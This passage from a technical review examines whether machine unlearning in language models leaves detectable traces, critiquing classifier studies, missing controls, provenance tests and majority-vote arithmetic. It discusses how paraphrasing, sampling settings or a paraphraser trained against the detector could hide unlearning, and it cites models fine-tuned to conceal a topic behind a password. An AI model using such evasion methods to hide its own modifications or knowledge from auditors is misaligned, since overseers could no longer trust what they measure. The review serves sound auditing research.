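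*Compared to What?* tests token probabilities on unlearned models most directly. Its models learned the birthplaces of invented people, then unlearned some of those birthplaces. On GPT-2 Small, a comparison model that had never learned the unlearned birthplaces gave the correct city an average log-probability of −9.0, while two NPO-unlearned models gave it −33 and −36. On Qwen3-0.6B, the RMU-unlearned model gave the correct city a log-probability 8 lower than the comparison model did, making it about 3,000 times less probable. The difference separated every unlearned model from the comparison model, with an AUC equivalent to 0.83 to 0.90.

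Part of the drop also appeared for people the models had never been taught about, for whom NPO lowered the correct city by 10 to 17 units. So the change wasn't confined to the forgotten facts, although the questions were of the same kind. An outsider would have trouble using this test because it requires knowing the forgotten answer and the probability of one very unlikely token, which would rarely be among the 5 to 20 tokens whose probabilities a service returns.

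The direction of the change isn't reliable either. *Compared to What?* cites *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) for the same unusually low probabilities, but the figure it quotes, 2.82 units below the never-learned level, is a loss, and a lower loss means that those models gave the forgotten facts too much probability. Yang and Yeung did find that gradient ascent and NPO could push the probability of the facts far below its level in a retrained model. They also found that most models unlearned with these and similar methods still showed knowledge of the facts when the question was reworded. A detector that looked only for suppressed answers would therefore miss some unlearned models.

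There is even less evidence on unrelated prompts. Chen and colleagues report that RMU lowered the average probability of the likeliest token on MMLU prompts only slightly, from 0.406 to 0.391 for Zephyr-7B and from 0.196 to 0.194 for Llama-3.1-8B. These small average changes could hide consistent differences on individual questions, but Chen and colleagues did not train a classifier to detect the trace from token probabilities. Zephyr-7B would be the best model for this test, since classifiers reach about 50% accuracy on its chat answers from text and 99% from activations. Training one classifier on the log-probabilities of the 20 likeliest tokens and another on the full list would show how much of the trace is lost at each stage between activations and text.

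## Does the classifier recognise unlearning, or any change to a model?

Chen and colleagues trained each binary classifier on answers from an original model and its unlearned copy, so the training data included no models altered in other ways. The activation-based classifiers are almost perfect on the models that supplied their training data, but they could achieve that by learning to recognise the original and labelling everything else "unlearned".

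Suppose a company downloads Yi-34B, fine-tunes it on customer-service conversations and puts it online. An attacker has a classifier trained to distinguish Yi-34B from a copy unlearned with RMU. The classifier must label each of the fine-tuned model's answers "original" or "unlearned", but neither label is right, because the company changed the model without unlearning anything.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on which label it chooses. On UltraChat, the text-based classifier for Yi-34B is right about 87% of the time. If it makes equally many mistakes on both models, it labels 87% of the unlearned model's answers "unlearned", and 13% of the original's. The label is then about seven times as likely for an answer from the unlearned model:

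$$\frac{P(\text{label "unlearned"} \mid \text{unlearned model})}{P(\text{label "unlearned"} \mid \text{original model})} = \frac{0.87}{0.13} \approx 7$$

Suppose the classifier also labels 80% of the answers from the company's fine-tuned model "unlearned". The unlearned model's answers would get that label only about 1.1 times as often (0.87/0.80), so the label would be almost useless for telling the two models apart. The 80% is invented, because Chen and colleagues tested only original and unlearned models.

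### The missing controls

Four kinds of control model would help to show what the classifier has learned:

| Control | If the classifier mostly answers "unlearned" | If it mostly answers "original" |
|---|---|---|
| The original after ordinary fine-tuning | It may be detecting any substantial change to the weights | This kind of fine-tuning doesn't produce the trace |
| A quantised copy of the original, with its weights stored less precisely to save memory | Small numerical changes are enough to set it off | It tolerates rounding of the weights |
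| The original after fine-tuning on the retain set alone | The part of the procedure meant to protect the model produces the trace | The trace depends on the forget loss |
| A model retrained without the forget set | It may be detecting missing knowledge, or just a different training run | It is detecting something specific to approximate unlearning |

The ordinary fine-tuning would have to change the model about as much as unlearning did. If it barely changed the outputs, the classifier would label them "original" because there was little change to detect. Matching the average change in next-token probabilities on harmless prompts would be better than matching the number of training steps, because 100 steps at a low learning rate may change the model less than ten at a high one.

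The retain-set control doesn't work for RMU. RMU's retain loss only penalises drift from the original model's hidden states, so the loss and its gradient are both zero at the start of training, and training on it alone would leave the model unchanged. A more useful control would change the same three layers by the same amount in a random direction. If the classifier labelled that model "unlearned" too, it would probably be detecting disturbance to those layers. For NPO, the retain-set control would work as long as the retain loss trains the model to predict retain-set text, because that would change the weights.

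Exact retraining from a new random start would produce a model that differs from the original even if the training data were the same. The researchers would therefore need a second retrained model whose training data included the forget set. Only a difference between the two retrained models could be due to the missing data.

This is impractical for Yi-34B but feasible on a small scale. *Forgetting-MarI* (2025) compares three versions of GPT-2 Large: one fine-tuned on both the retain and forget data, the same model after unlearning, and one trained only on the retain data. Its detector tests whether a particular text was in the training data and doesn't classify whole models, but a trace classifier could use the same three versions.

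A result of "original" would also need careful interpretation, because a binary classifier cannot output "neither" and might assign an unfamiliar model to either class for no meaningful reason. A stronger experiment would train the classifier with three labels (original, fine-tuned and unlearned), then test it on models fine-tuned on data not seen in its training. If it still distinguished unlearned models from these, it would have learned something more specific than whether a model had been changed.

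### Ordinary fine-tuning is detectable too

There is good reason to expect that harmless changes would be detectable. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduces a test for whether an online service is running the model it claims to run. The tester collects completions to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same probability distribution.

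For each prompt, the test compares how similar completions are within each set with how similar they are between sets. If P is the trusted model's distribution and Q is the service's, the difference is

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\;y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')]$$

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. The function k(y, y′) counts the positions at which two completions have the same token. Suppose two completions agree at six positions on average if they come from the same source, and at five if they come from different sources. The MMD is then 6 + 6 − 2 × 5 = 2, before rescaling. The tester repeatedly draws both sets from the trusted model and recalculates the MMD to find out how often chance alone would produce a value that large.

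Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and an average of ten completions per prompt from each model, each up to 50 tokens long. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test detected quantised and watermarked copies with a median power of 77.4%. (Power is the probability of detecting a real difference.)

They then fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples. After one pass through the data (42 steps), the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the training data was computer code and the test used prompts to continue Wikipedia paragraphs. Gao and colleagues suggest that it may be difficult to confine the effects of full fine-tuning to one kind of text, and they mention unlearning as a case where this could matter.

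So unlearning is not the only change to a model that can alter its answers to unrelated prompts. The fine-tuning was gentle compared with the main study's NPO run on Llama-3.1-8B, which took 140 steps at a learning rate 20 times higher. But the test compares about 250 completions from each model at once, whereas the trace classifier classifies one answer at a time. The result therefore doesn't show that a classifier could recognise individual answers from a fine-tuned model, or that it would confuse them with answers from an unlearned one.

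An outsider would probably encounter such changes. Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 produced outputs with a different distribution from those of the weights Meta had released. Some deviations were as large as the difference between two unrelated models. For one provider's version of Llama-3 8B, the MMD from the released weights was 0.03, the same as between Llama-3 8B and GPT-3.5-Turbo. If a trace classifier responds to any change, it could label many of these services "unlearned".

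The effect of quantisation is harder to predict. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) applied the same kind of test to quantised versions of a smaller model and found that power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%. It also found that two instances of the same model could appear quite different because they ran on different software, even when one came from a reputable provider. This suggests running the untouched original on different software as another control. A classifier that labelled those answers "unlearned" would be unreliable for any online service.

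*DiFR* (2025) describes the rank-based uniformity test, which also tests for any difference between models. The tester takes one completion from the service and typically 100 from a trusted copy, then ranks them all using the trusted copy's probabilities. If the models are the same, the service's completion should be equally likely to appear at any rank. Like the MMD test, this test needs no examples of unlearned models and can show that a model has changed, but it can't identify the cause.

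Even an instruction in the prompt can change a model's outputs enough for a classifier to detect. Ashok and colleagues prompted models of about 7 to 12 billion parameters to hide a topic. A classifier trained on the same model's answers to unrelated prompts could sometimes detect this, with at most 73% accuracy. A provider's hidden instructions to a chat model might therefore also affect a trace classifier's result.

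### Does a classifier trained on one model work on another?

If a classifier had only learned to recognise its own original model, it should fail on a different family. Chen and colleagues tested this for RMU with activation-based classifiers. Each column of the table is a classifier trained on one model, and each row is the model it had to judge:

| Model judged | Trained on Zephyr | Trained on Llama | Trained on Qwen | Trained on Yi |
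|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 99.87% | 57.96% | 95.45% | 94.24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.03% | 99.58% | 82.45% | 75.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.45% | 48.95% | 98.45% | 95.35% |
| Yi-34B | 98.89% | 52.43% | 98.96% | 99.93% |

The classifiers trained on Zephyr, Qwen and Yi score 94% to 99% on one another's models and 75% to 82% on Llama. The classifier trained on Llama scores 49% to 58% on the other models, which is close to guessing. Chen and colleagues write that the first three generalise with accuracies between 82.45% and 99.58%, but two of the three score about 75% on Llama, and 99.58% is the Llama classifier's accuracy on Llama itself.

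The high scores are the best evidence that the classifiers learned more than how to recognise one original model. The classifier trained on Zephyr had not seen outputs from either the original Qwen or its unlearned copy. If it labelled everything except the original Zephyr "unlearned", it would score 50% on Qwen. It scored 99.45%, so it must have used some difference that RMU produced in both model families.

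That difference still might not be specific to unlearning. All four models lost knowledge of the same topics through the same method, so the common signal could come from RMU, from losing WMDP knowledge, or from any training that disturbs similar layers. Giving the Zephyr classifier activations from a fine-tuned Qwen model would be a simple way to narrow this down. The classifier already works well on Qwen, so if it labelled the fine-tuned model "unlearned", the unfamiliar model family would probably not be the reason.

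The results of about 75% on Llama have a possible explanation in the test set. Half the prompts were forget-relevant and half were forget-irrelevant, so the overall accuracy is

$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}A_{\text{relevant}} + \tfrac{1}{2}A_{\text{irrelevant}}$$

A classifier that was perfect on prompts about the forgotten topic and guessed on the unrelated half would score 75%. If that is what happened, the classifiers trained on Zephyr and Yi detected Llama's unlearning only when the question was about the forgotten topic. If the Qwen classifier was also perfect on that topic, its overall score of 82.45% would correspond to about 65% on unrelated prompts.

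However, a classifier would also score 75% if it correctly labelled all of the original model's answers and half of the unlearned model's, whatever the topic. Chen and colleagues report only one accuracy for each pair of models, so we can't tell which explanation is right. Separate accuracies for the two kinds of prompt would show which one is.

### The puzzle of different activation sizes

Testing a classifier on another model's activations is difficult because they may differ in length from those it was trained on. Chen and colleagues compressed longer activations with a method such as principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions along which the data varies most, and padded shorter ones with zeros.

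The paper's example of resizing goes from 409,600 numbers per answer for Zephyr to 512,000 for Llama. The second figure seems to be a mistake, since Llama's vectors have 4,096 numbers, the same as Zephyr's. It matches Qwen2.5-14B, whose vectors have 5,120. If so, moving between Zephyr and Llama required no resizing, so resizing can't explain why accuracy was only 75.03% in one direction and 57.96% in the other.

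The successes are harder to explain. Separately trained models don't share a coordinate system, so the tenth number in Zephyr's vector has no particular relation to the tenth in Qwen's. PCA doesn't solve this, because it gives each model its own new axes. Yet a classifier trained on Zephyr's coordinates worked almost perfectly on Qwen's, and even did slightly better than the classifier trained on Qwen, which scored 98.45%.

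The classifier may rely on a coarse property that doesn't depend on the coordinates, such as the overall spread of the activations. It may instead rely on response length, if answers shorter than 100 tokens leave blank positions in the input. These guesses would be easy to test by training a small classifier on just the response length and the average size of the activations. If it transferred as well as the full classifier, the common signal would be much less specific than an "unlearning fingerprint".

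Chen and colleagues conclude that a better detector would have to account for differences between models, and suggest training on several models. A leave-one-out experiment would check whether this helps by training the detector on three model families and testing it on the fourth.

### What about text alone?

Chen and colleagues report no test of whether the text-based classifiers transfer between models. This is a serious gap for an attacker who can see only text and doesn't have the suspect model's original version, because they would have to train the classifier on another model's outputs. Even NPO's obvious traces might not transfer, since NPO damages different models in different ways.

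The closest evidence is from Ashok and colleagues, whose text classifiers recognised models trained to hide a topic even when neither the model nor the topic was in the classifiers' training data. They interpret this as evidence of a distinctive pattern. But the "honest" models were all unmodified base models, and only the models trained to hide knowledge had been fine-tuned, so the classifiers may have recognised fine-tuning in general.

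Their training data makes this a concern. One third of the examples taught the model not to answer questions about the hidden topic. Another third taught it to answer them correctly when the password was present, and the last third came from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and responses. The classifier might therefore recognise the style a model picks up from Alpaca. A model fine-tuned only on the Alpaca examples would have been a good control.

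Another experiment by Ashok and colleagues produced the kind of false alarm that controls are meant to catch. They adapted an earlier lie detector, which classifies a model's answers to a fixed set of yes-or-no questions, and trained it on every model except the one being tested. It wrongly classified the untouched Llama3-70B as hiding knowledge.

### One classifier for eight models

Chen and colleagues also trained a text-based classifier to choose among eight labels, one for each of the four models' original and unlearned versions. Random guessing would give 12.5% accuracy. After RMU, the classifier easily assigned WMDP answers to the right model, but not Zephyr-7B's MMLU answers. They ran a separate eight-way test for NPO.

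The multi-class task is harder than the binary one because the classifier has to tell the model families apart as well as detect unlearning. The result shows that a single classifier can handle several models and still detect traces of unlearning when there are more than two labels. That would help an attacker who has a short list of possible models but doesn't know which one a service uses.

The classifier might tell Yi-34B from its unlearned copy by differences in writing style, much as Sun and colleagues used a similar text classifier to tell language models apart. All eight models were in the training data, so it never had to recognise unlearning in an unfamiliar one. The results therefore don't show that it can recognise unlearning in general.

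Chen and colleagues say the eight-way results show that unlearning traces are "model-dependent signals rather than artifacts of binary detection". But if the traces were entirely model-dependent, the activation-based classifiers should not have transferred so well. Both results could be explained if RMU causes a similar change inside different models and that change affects each model's writing differently. Testing whether text-based classifiers transfer would help to check this, as would adding four labels to the eight-way classifier for fine-tuned versions of the same models.

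Chen and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from changing the classifier's head. For RMU-unlearned Llama-3.1-8B, a head with a residual connection raised text-based accuracy by about 1.4 to 2.4 points, and a deeper head lowered it by about 2 to 3. They write that neither improved performance, and infer that detection depends fundamentally on an unlearning signal. The residual head did slightly better on all three prompt sources, although the gain could be noise. But changing the head can't show whether the signal comes from unlearning, because the training data contains no models changed in other ways.

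### Tests for whether two models are related

Research on where a model came from has a different goal but offers useful methods. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two models were trained from independent random starting weights. Its main tests use weights and internal activations, although Chen and colleagues describe it as a comparison of outputs.

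Reordering the hidden units in a layer doesn't change the model's output, as long as their connections move with them. A fine-tuned copy usually keeps its parent's order, while two models with separate random starts would share an order only by chance. One version of the test therefore matches each unit in the first model to a similar unit in the second, then checks whether the matched units are in the same positions.

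Zhu and colleagues applied their tests to 21 models with the same architecture, which form 210 pairs. The tests correctly identified all 69 related pairs, including Llama 2 and a version with 750 billion tokens of further training. They would almost certainly also classify an RMU-unlearned model as related to its original, since RMU changes only a few layers. The same is true of the customer-service version of Yi-34B, so the tests can't distinguish unlearning from fine-tuning.

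For comparison, they also measured how much the models' next-token probabilities differed, but this didn't reliably identify related models. CodeLlama, which derives from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 than two independently trained models did. The size of a change in outputs is evidently a poor guide to its cause.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, use only outputs, but they compare the suspect with several other models. For T short prompts, they calculate how often the suspected parent f and the suspect g choose the same next token:

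$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_j)=g(x_j)\right]$$

They also calculate the agreement between g and each of several unrelated control models. If g agrees with f on 60% of prompts and with the closest control on 35%, g probably derives from f. If the closest control reaches 59%, the 60% is very weak evidence that g derives from f. They report a relationship only if g agrees with f significantly more than with every control, after correcting for multiple comparisons.

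On two collections totalling over 600 models, each with at most 4 billion parameters, the test found 80% to 90% of the relationships that existed between models, and 90% to 95% of those it reported were real. The test could help an attacker work out which original model a suspect model came from, before trying to determine whether the suspect had undergone unlearning.

Other provenance tests need different information. *Stemma* (2026) needs next-token scores from the source model but only text from the suspect model, and it counts any derived model as related. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) needs the original model's training data, which developers may not want to disclose. Neither test is designed to identify what kind of change was made.

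### A baseline for unlearning

Trace detection could borrow the control models from Nikolić and colleagues, using ordinary fine-tuned versions of the original in place of unrelated models. Let u be the share of the suspect's answers that the classifier labels "unlearned", and $u_i$ the share for the i-th fine-tuned control. With n answers from each, a standard test of the difference is

$$z_i = \frac{u-u_i}{\sqrt{2\bar u(1-\bar u)/n}}, \qquad \bar u = \frac{u+u_i}{2}$$

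If u is 87%, $u_i$ is 80% and n is 300, then $z_i$ is about 2.3. By chance alone, the suspect would exceed the control by that much only about 1% of the time. The suspect would have to exceed every control, with a correction for the number of comparisons.

Even then, the result would depend on suitable controls. The classifier might, for example, flag a model fine-tuned on poetry more often than any control trained on customer-service chats or computer code. The controls should therefore cover many kinds of data and several strengths of training, and some should lose as much general ability as the unlearned model did.

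No published study appears to have tested a trace classifier in this way. The first step would take fairly little work, because many fine-tuned versions of popular open models are already public. Researchers could collect answers from these models and run the existing classifiers on those answers, without unlearning or fine-tuning any more models.

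## What happens when answers are paraphrased, resampled or pooled?

The accuracies so far are for text exactly as the models wrote it, but a provider could pass every answer through a second model that rewords it. To test whether this would hide unlearning, Chen and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to paraphrase the test material, without retraining their Llama-3.1-8B classifiers. They prompted Qwen to preserve the meaning strictly and to add or remove no information.

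| Test prompts | RMU, as written | RMU, paraphrased | NPO, as written | NPO, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 93.24% | 92.87% | 100% | 98.59% |
| MMLU | 78.87% | 78.12% | 99.72% | 98.31% |
| UltraChat | 67.60% | 67.44% | 99.72% | 99.15% |

Paraphrasing the answers lowered detection accuracy by less than one percentage point for RMU and by at most 1.41 points for NPO, so rewording appears to do little to hide unlearning.

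However, it isn't clear what Qwen reworded. The appendix text says Qwen paraphrased each response, but the caption of the results table says Qwen rewrote the original queries. If it rewrote the queries, the classifiers received the Llama models' unaltered answers to slightly different questions. Accuracy should then stay about the same, and the test would only show that the classifiers don't depend on the exact wording of a question.

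The WMDP results make it hard to rule out the second reading. If RMU-unlearned Llama answers questions about viruses with the kind of incoherent text that Yi-34B produces, those answers have no meaning for a paraphraser to preserve. Qwen might return them unchanged, tidy them into sentences, or reply that the text makes no sense. The classifier had presumably seen neither of the last two kinds of output in training, yet it lost only 0.37 points.

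### What survives rewriting

Sun and colleagues ran a clearer test of rewriting, though their task was to identify which language model wrote a text. They collected 11,000 texts from each model, using 10,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. One group contained five commercial chat models from late 2024 and early 2025 (versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek), so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The other two groups each contained four open models, one group with chat training and the other without, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

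They then altered the texts in several ways and trained a new classifier on each altered version:

| Text | Commercial chat models | Open chat models | Open models without chat training |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 97.8% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Paraphrased | 91.4% | 92.2% | 71.7% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% | 92.7% | 74.0% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% | 57.5% | 44.7% |

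(Elsewhere in the paper, the figure for unaltered commercial texts is 97.1%.)

Shuffling the words destroys the sentences but keeps the vocabulary, and the classifiers still did well. Even a simple linear classifier using only single words and word pairs reached 85.5% accuracy on the commercial models. ChatGPT often opened with "certainly", while Claude tended to use phrases such as "according to the text". Paraphrasing and translation remove many of these words and phrases but keep what a text mentions and how much detail it gives, which was apparently enough to identify most of the texts. Summarizing discards much of the detail, and it lowered accuracy by about 40 points for the chat models.

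Traces of unlearning might survive paraphrasing for the same reason. When Yi-34B and its RMU-unlearned copy discussed clustering algorithms, the original described what each algorithm does and the copy mostly described what each is good for. A faithful paraphrase would keep that difference.

The size of the drop is still puzzling. Sun and colleagues trained new classifiers on the rewritten text, which should make the task easier, but paraphrasing still lowered their scores by 4 to 16 points. Chen and colleagues' classifiers were not trained on paraphrased text, yet their scores barely fell. Qwen may have made only light changes, or the classifiers may depend mostly on content. We would also expect such a small drop if Qwen had paraphrased the questions.

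Commercial models also probably differ from each other much more than a model differs from its unlearned copy. Four sizes of Qwen2.5 may be a closer comparison, since models from one family share much of their training. A four-way classifier identified which size wrote an unaltered answer with 59.8% accuracy, and accuracy for pairs ranged from 63.1% to 85.5%. Sun and colleagues don't report how paraphrasing affects these subtler differences, so their 91% accuracy is weak evidence that a faint trace of RMU would survive paraphrasing.

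A stronger test of trace detection would paraphrase the answers, publish examples, and measure accuracy with both the old classifier and a new one trained on paraphrases. Results from the old classifier would show whether a provider could defeat an existing detector by paraphrasing, while the new one is needed to check whether the trace is still in the text.

### The resampling test needs the correct answer

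A model can answer the same question differently each time it is sampled. To test how this affects detection, Chen and colleagues sampled K answers to each question at a temperature of 0.5 and counted a case as correct if the classifier labelled *any* of them correctly, a measure they call Pass@K. Accuracy rose with K, and they conclude that traces of unlearning persist across decoding strategies.

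Pass@K can't support that conclusion, because picking out the correct prediction requires knowing the true label, which is what the detector is supposed to find. Suppose the classifier labels three answers from a suspect model "unlearned", "original" and "original". Pass@3 counts this as a success whether the model is unlearned or original.

The measure also rewards guessing. If each prediction is right with probability p and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of K predictions is right is

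$$\text{Pass@}K = 1-(1-p)^K$$

A coin toss has p = 0.5, so it would score 87.5% with three answers and 96.9% with five. The RMU classifiers did worse than the coin on both kinds of unrelated prompt:

| | One answer | Any of three | Any of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU on MMLU, reported | 78.87% | 82.54% | 84.63% |
| RMU on MMLU, if errors were independent | 78.87% | 99.1% | almost 100% |
| RMU on UltraChat, reported | 67.60% | 73.43% | 74.61% |
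| RMU on UltraChat, if errors were independent | 67.60% | 96.6% | 99.6% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 87.5% | 96.9% |

A coin would score better here without being a better detector, because its mistakes are independent, whereas the classifier tends to make the same mistake on every answer to a question. On MMLU, the classifier was wrong about all five answers in 15.37% of cases, compared with an error rate of 21.13% on single answers in the original test. If the change of temperature made little difference, it would repeat roughly three-quarters of its single-answer mistakes on all five answers.

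One reason may be that the answers are similar. For the commercial chat models, Sun and colleagues found an average ROUGE-1 of 0.660 between answers that the same model gave to the same prompt, and 0.499 between answers from different models. The 0.249 between Yi-34B's MMLU answers and those of its RMU-unlearned copy looks low even for two unrelated models, though the prompts and answer lengths differ too much for a direct comparison.

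Asking the same question repeatedly is therefore a poor way to collect evidence. If errors on answers to one question have a correlation of ρ, then in an average or a vote, m answers are worth about

$$m_{\text{effective}} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. A standard model in which the error rate varies from question to question (the beta-binomial) fits the Pass@3 result on MMLU with a ρ of about 0.85. Five answers to one question would then be worth only 1.1 independent answers. An observer with a limited number of queries should ask a different question each time.

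Chen and colleagues don't report ordinary accuracy on single answers at a temperature of 0.5, so we can't tell whether the change in temperature helped or hurt the classifier. Reporting this accuracy at several temperatures would have tested the effect of resampling. The 99.93% they report for NPO is impossible with 710 predictions, because a single mistake would lower accuracy to 99.86%. They may have averaged several runs or used a different number of answers.

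### Sampling settings can defeat a text detector

An observer often doesn't know what sampling settings a service uses, but Sun and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary settings may not matter much. They generated text from Llama-3.1-8B with four sampling methods and trained classifiers to tell the methods apart. The highest accuracy for any pair was 59.6%, where guessing gives 50%. With five temperatures from 0 to 1, a classifier reached 37.9%, where guessing gives 20%. Changing the settings within this range is evidently much harder to detect than changing the model.

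Less ordinary settings can be a serious problem for detectors that distinguish machine-written text from human writing. Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, took 2,000 human texts and generated a counterpart to each with Llama-3.2-3B under 37 different settings. They trained a classifier based on RoBERTa, a text encoder similar to BERT, on one setting at a time and tested it on the others. Some of the settings used a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse tokens that have already appeared. These are average accuracies for groups of settings:

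| Training text | Tested on temperatures below 1 | Tested on temperatures above 1 | Tested on repetition penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperatures below 1 | 95% | 63% | 68% |
| Temperatures above 1 | 52% | 95% | 88% |
| Repetition penalties | 57% | 98% | 96% |
| Mixture of all settings | 96% | 98% | 98% |

Dubois and colleagues found that a detector trained on a model's low-temperature text often missed the same model's high-temperature text, and that one trained on high-temperature text did even worse on low-temperature text. Training on a mixture of temperatures gave at least 95% accuracy on every setting. But when they replaced the human test articles with news from a different source, average accuracy fell to 72%.

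Detectors that need no labelled examples failed more severely. Binoculars, which relies on language models predicting machine text better than human text, had an AUC of 0.993 at a temperature of 0.5 but 0.020 at 1.1. At the higher temperature, it almost always ranked machine text as more human than the human text. A mild repetition penalty of 1.05 lowered the AUC to 0.071.

Trace detection differs from this task because the text comes from a language model either way, so a change of settings can affect the original's answers as well as the unlearned model's. A repetition penalty might suppress the loops in an RMU-unlearned model's answers about viruses, removing an easy clue. A high temperature might make the original write nonsense, which the classifier could mistake for a sign of unlearning. These are predictions, because the only other setting Chen and colleagues report is the Pass@K test.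 The remedy that worked for Dubois and colleagues would be easy to try, because anyone who can run both models can generate training answers at many settings.

### From single answers to a verdict on the model

An observer usually wants to classify a whole model rather than a single answer, and can ask it as many questions as the service allows. The simplest way to combine the results is a majority vote. The observer asks n different questions and concludes that the model is unlearned if the classifier labels more than half of the answers as coming from an unlearned model.

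Suppose that the errors are independent and that the classifier is right with the same probability p for both models. The chance that the vote is right, and the approximate number of answers needed for a 95% chance, are

$$P(\text{right}) = \sum_{k>n/2}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}, \qquad n \approx \frac{1.645^2\,p(1-p)}{(p-0.5)^2}$$

The 1.645 comes from the bell curve, where 5% of the area lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. The number of answers, n, depends mostly on how far p is above one half. Halving that distance roughly quadruples n.

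Modest accuracy on single answers can support a confident verdict on a model after a short conversation. The text-based classifier is right on 67.60% of chat answers from RMU-unlearned Llama-3.1-8B, so about 20 answers would be enough. For Yi-34B, it is right on 87.46%, so three would be enough.

For Zephyr-7B, the classifier's 53.68% accuracy on MMLU means that a vote would need about 500 answers, which is still practical. But that estimate is very uncertain. The margin of error is about 3.7 points, so the true accuracy could be 57.3%, which would require only about 125 answers, or almost exactly 50%, in which case no number would help. On UltraChat, an accuracy of 50.14% means that a vote would need about 345,000 answers, and there is no good reason to think the classifier does better than chance, which it must for voting to help.

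The assumption of independent errors is reasonable if the observer draws questions at random from the same broad collection used to measure p. It is less reasonable if many questions concern the same subject, because the classifier may tend to misclassify all the answers, as it does with repeated answers to one question. An observer who asks 500 questions about cooking might learn much less than the formula implies.

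### Unequal error rates can break the vote

Using a majority vote also assumes that the classifier makes mistakes equally often on both models. Chen and colleagues report a single accuracy for each set of prompts, averaged over the original and unlearned models. The error rates on the two models could be very different and still give the same average.

Let a be the share of the unlearned model's answers that the classifier labels "unlearned", and b the share of the original's answers that get the same label. With equal numbers of answers from the two models, the accuracy is

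$$p = \frac{a+(1-b)}{2}$$

Llama's 67.60% accuracy on UltraChat could mean that the classifier labels 67.6% of the unlearned model's answers "unlearned" and 32.4% of the original's. But those rates could also be 90% and 54.8%. In that case, a majority vote over enough answers would label both models "unlearned". With 500 answers, it would mislabel the original about 98% of the time. Collecting more answers would make this error more likely, because more than half of the original's answers are labeled "unlearned".

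The classifier's labels would still be informative, since one model gets the "unlearned" label much more often than the other. The observer only has to move the threshold from 50% to somewhere between the two models' rates, b and a. With a threshold of about 77%, around 15 answers, slightly fewer than in the balanced case, would give roughly 95% accuracy for each model. Using the classifier's scores instead of its yes-or-no labels might reduce the number further.

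Setting the threshold requires knowing a and b, which must be measured on labelled answers from both models. Whoever trained the classifier has such answers and can measure both rates on questions held out from training. The rates may change if the service uses a different temperature or paraphrases its answers, even if the average accuracy stays the same. For instance, a paraphraser that made all text smoother might lower both a and b. The old threshold would then miss unlearned models that a recalculated one could still detect.

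This is a good reason to publish a and b separately, which would need no further experiments.

### When few models are unlearned

An auditor or attacker might search a large collection of models for unlearned ones. Even if each verdict is 95% accurate, most of the flagged models may not have undergone unlearning.

Suppose that one model in 50 has undergone unlearning, and the search covers 1,000 models. The 20 unlearned models produce 19 correct flags. The other 980 produce 49 false ones, because 5% of them fail the test. Only 19 of the 68 flagged models, or 28%, are actually unlearned. The general formula, with π for the share of models that are unlearned, H for the share of those that the test flags, and F for the share of other models that it flags, is

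$$P(\text{unlearned}\mid\text{flagged}) = \frac{\pi H}{\pi H+(1-\pi)F}$$

When π is small, F matters most. Collecting more answers can reduce it with little extra work, provided that the earlier assumptions hold. Suppose the balanced classifier with 67.6% accuracy labels 40 answers from each model instead of 20, and the search flags a model only if at least 22 of them are labelled "unlearned". The search would still flag about 19 of the 20 unlearned models but only two or three of the others, so almost nine in ten flags would be correct.

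That calculation treats the 980 other models as untouched originals. A real collection of Llama models would consist largely of fine-tuned and compressed versions, and nobody knows how often the classifier would label their answers "unlearned". If it did so most of the time for one in ten of the other models, the search would produce about 98 more false flags, and the share of correct flags would fall to about 16%. Asking more questions wouldn't help, because the classifier would be consistently wrong about those models. The lack of control models is therefore a more serious obstacle to searching on this scale than the sample size, which is easy to increase.

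### A paraphraser trained to evade the classifier

Qwen paraphrased the answers without information about the classifier, and its instructions were to preserve meaning rather than hide unlearning. A provider determined to hide unlearning could train a paraphraser against the classifier, rewarding it whenever the classifier labeled a reworded answer "original". Chen and colleagues didn't test this, and no published study appears to have tried it against a trace classifier.

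Research on machine-written text suggests that training a model to avoid detection could work on single answers. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025), in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, report that many attacks, including this kind of training, weaken standard detectors but leave the style of machine text recognisable enough for detectors that compare style using a few examples. They also describe an attack that evaded every detector they considered, including those based on style, but human and machine text became distinguishable again as the number of documents grew.

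Pooling could limit a trace-evading paraphraser in the same way. If the paraphraser lowered the classifier's accuracy on Llama's chat answers from 67.6% to 55%, the observer would need about 270 answers instead of 20, which is inconvenient but feasible.

A paraphraser that pushed accuracy *below* 50% would be harder to deal with. If the classifier labelled most of the unlearned model's answers "original", a majority vote would give the model that label too, and more answers would only make the wrong verdict look more certain. To correct the threshold or train a new classifier, the observer would need labelled examples of paraphrased text, which would be difficult to get if the provider kept the paraphraser private.

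## Does the trace survive later fine-tuning, compression or distillation?

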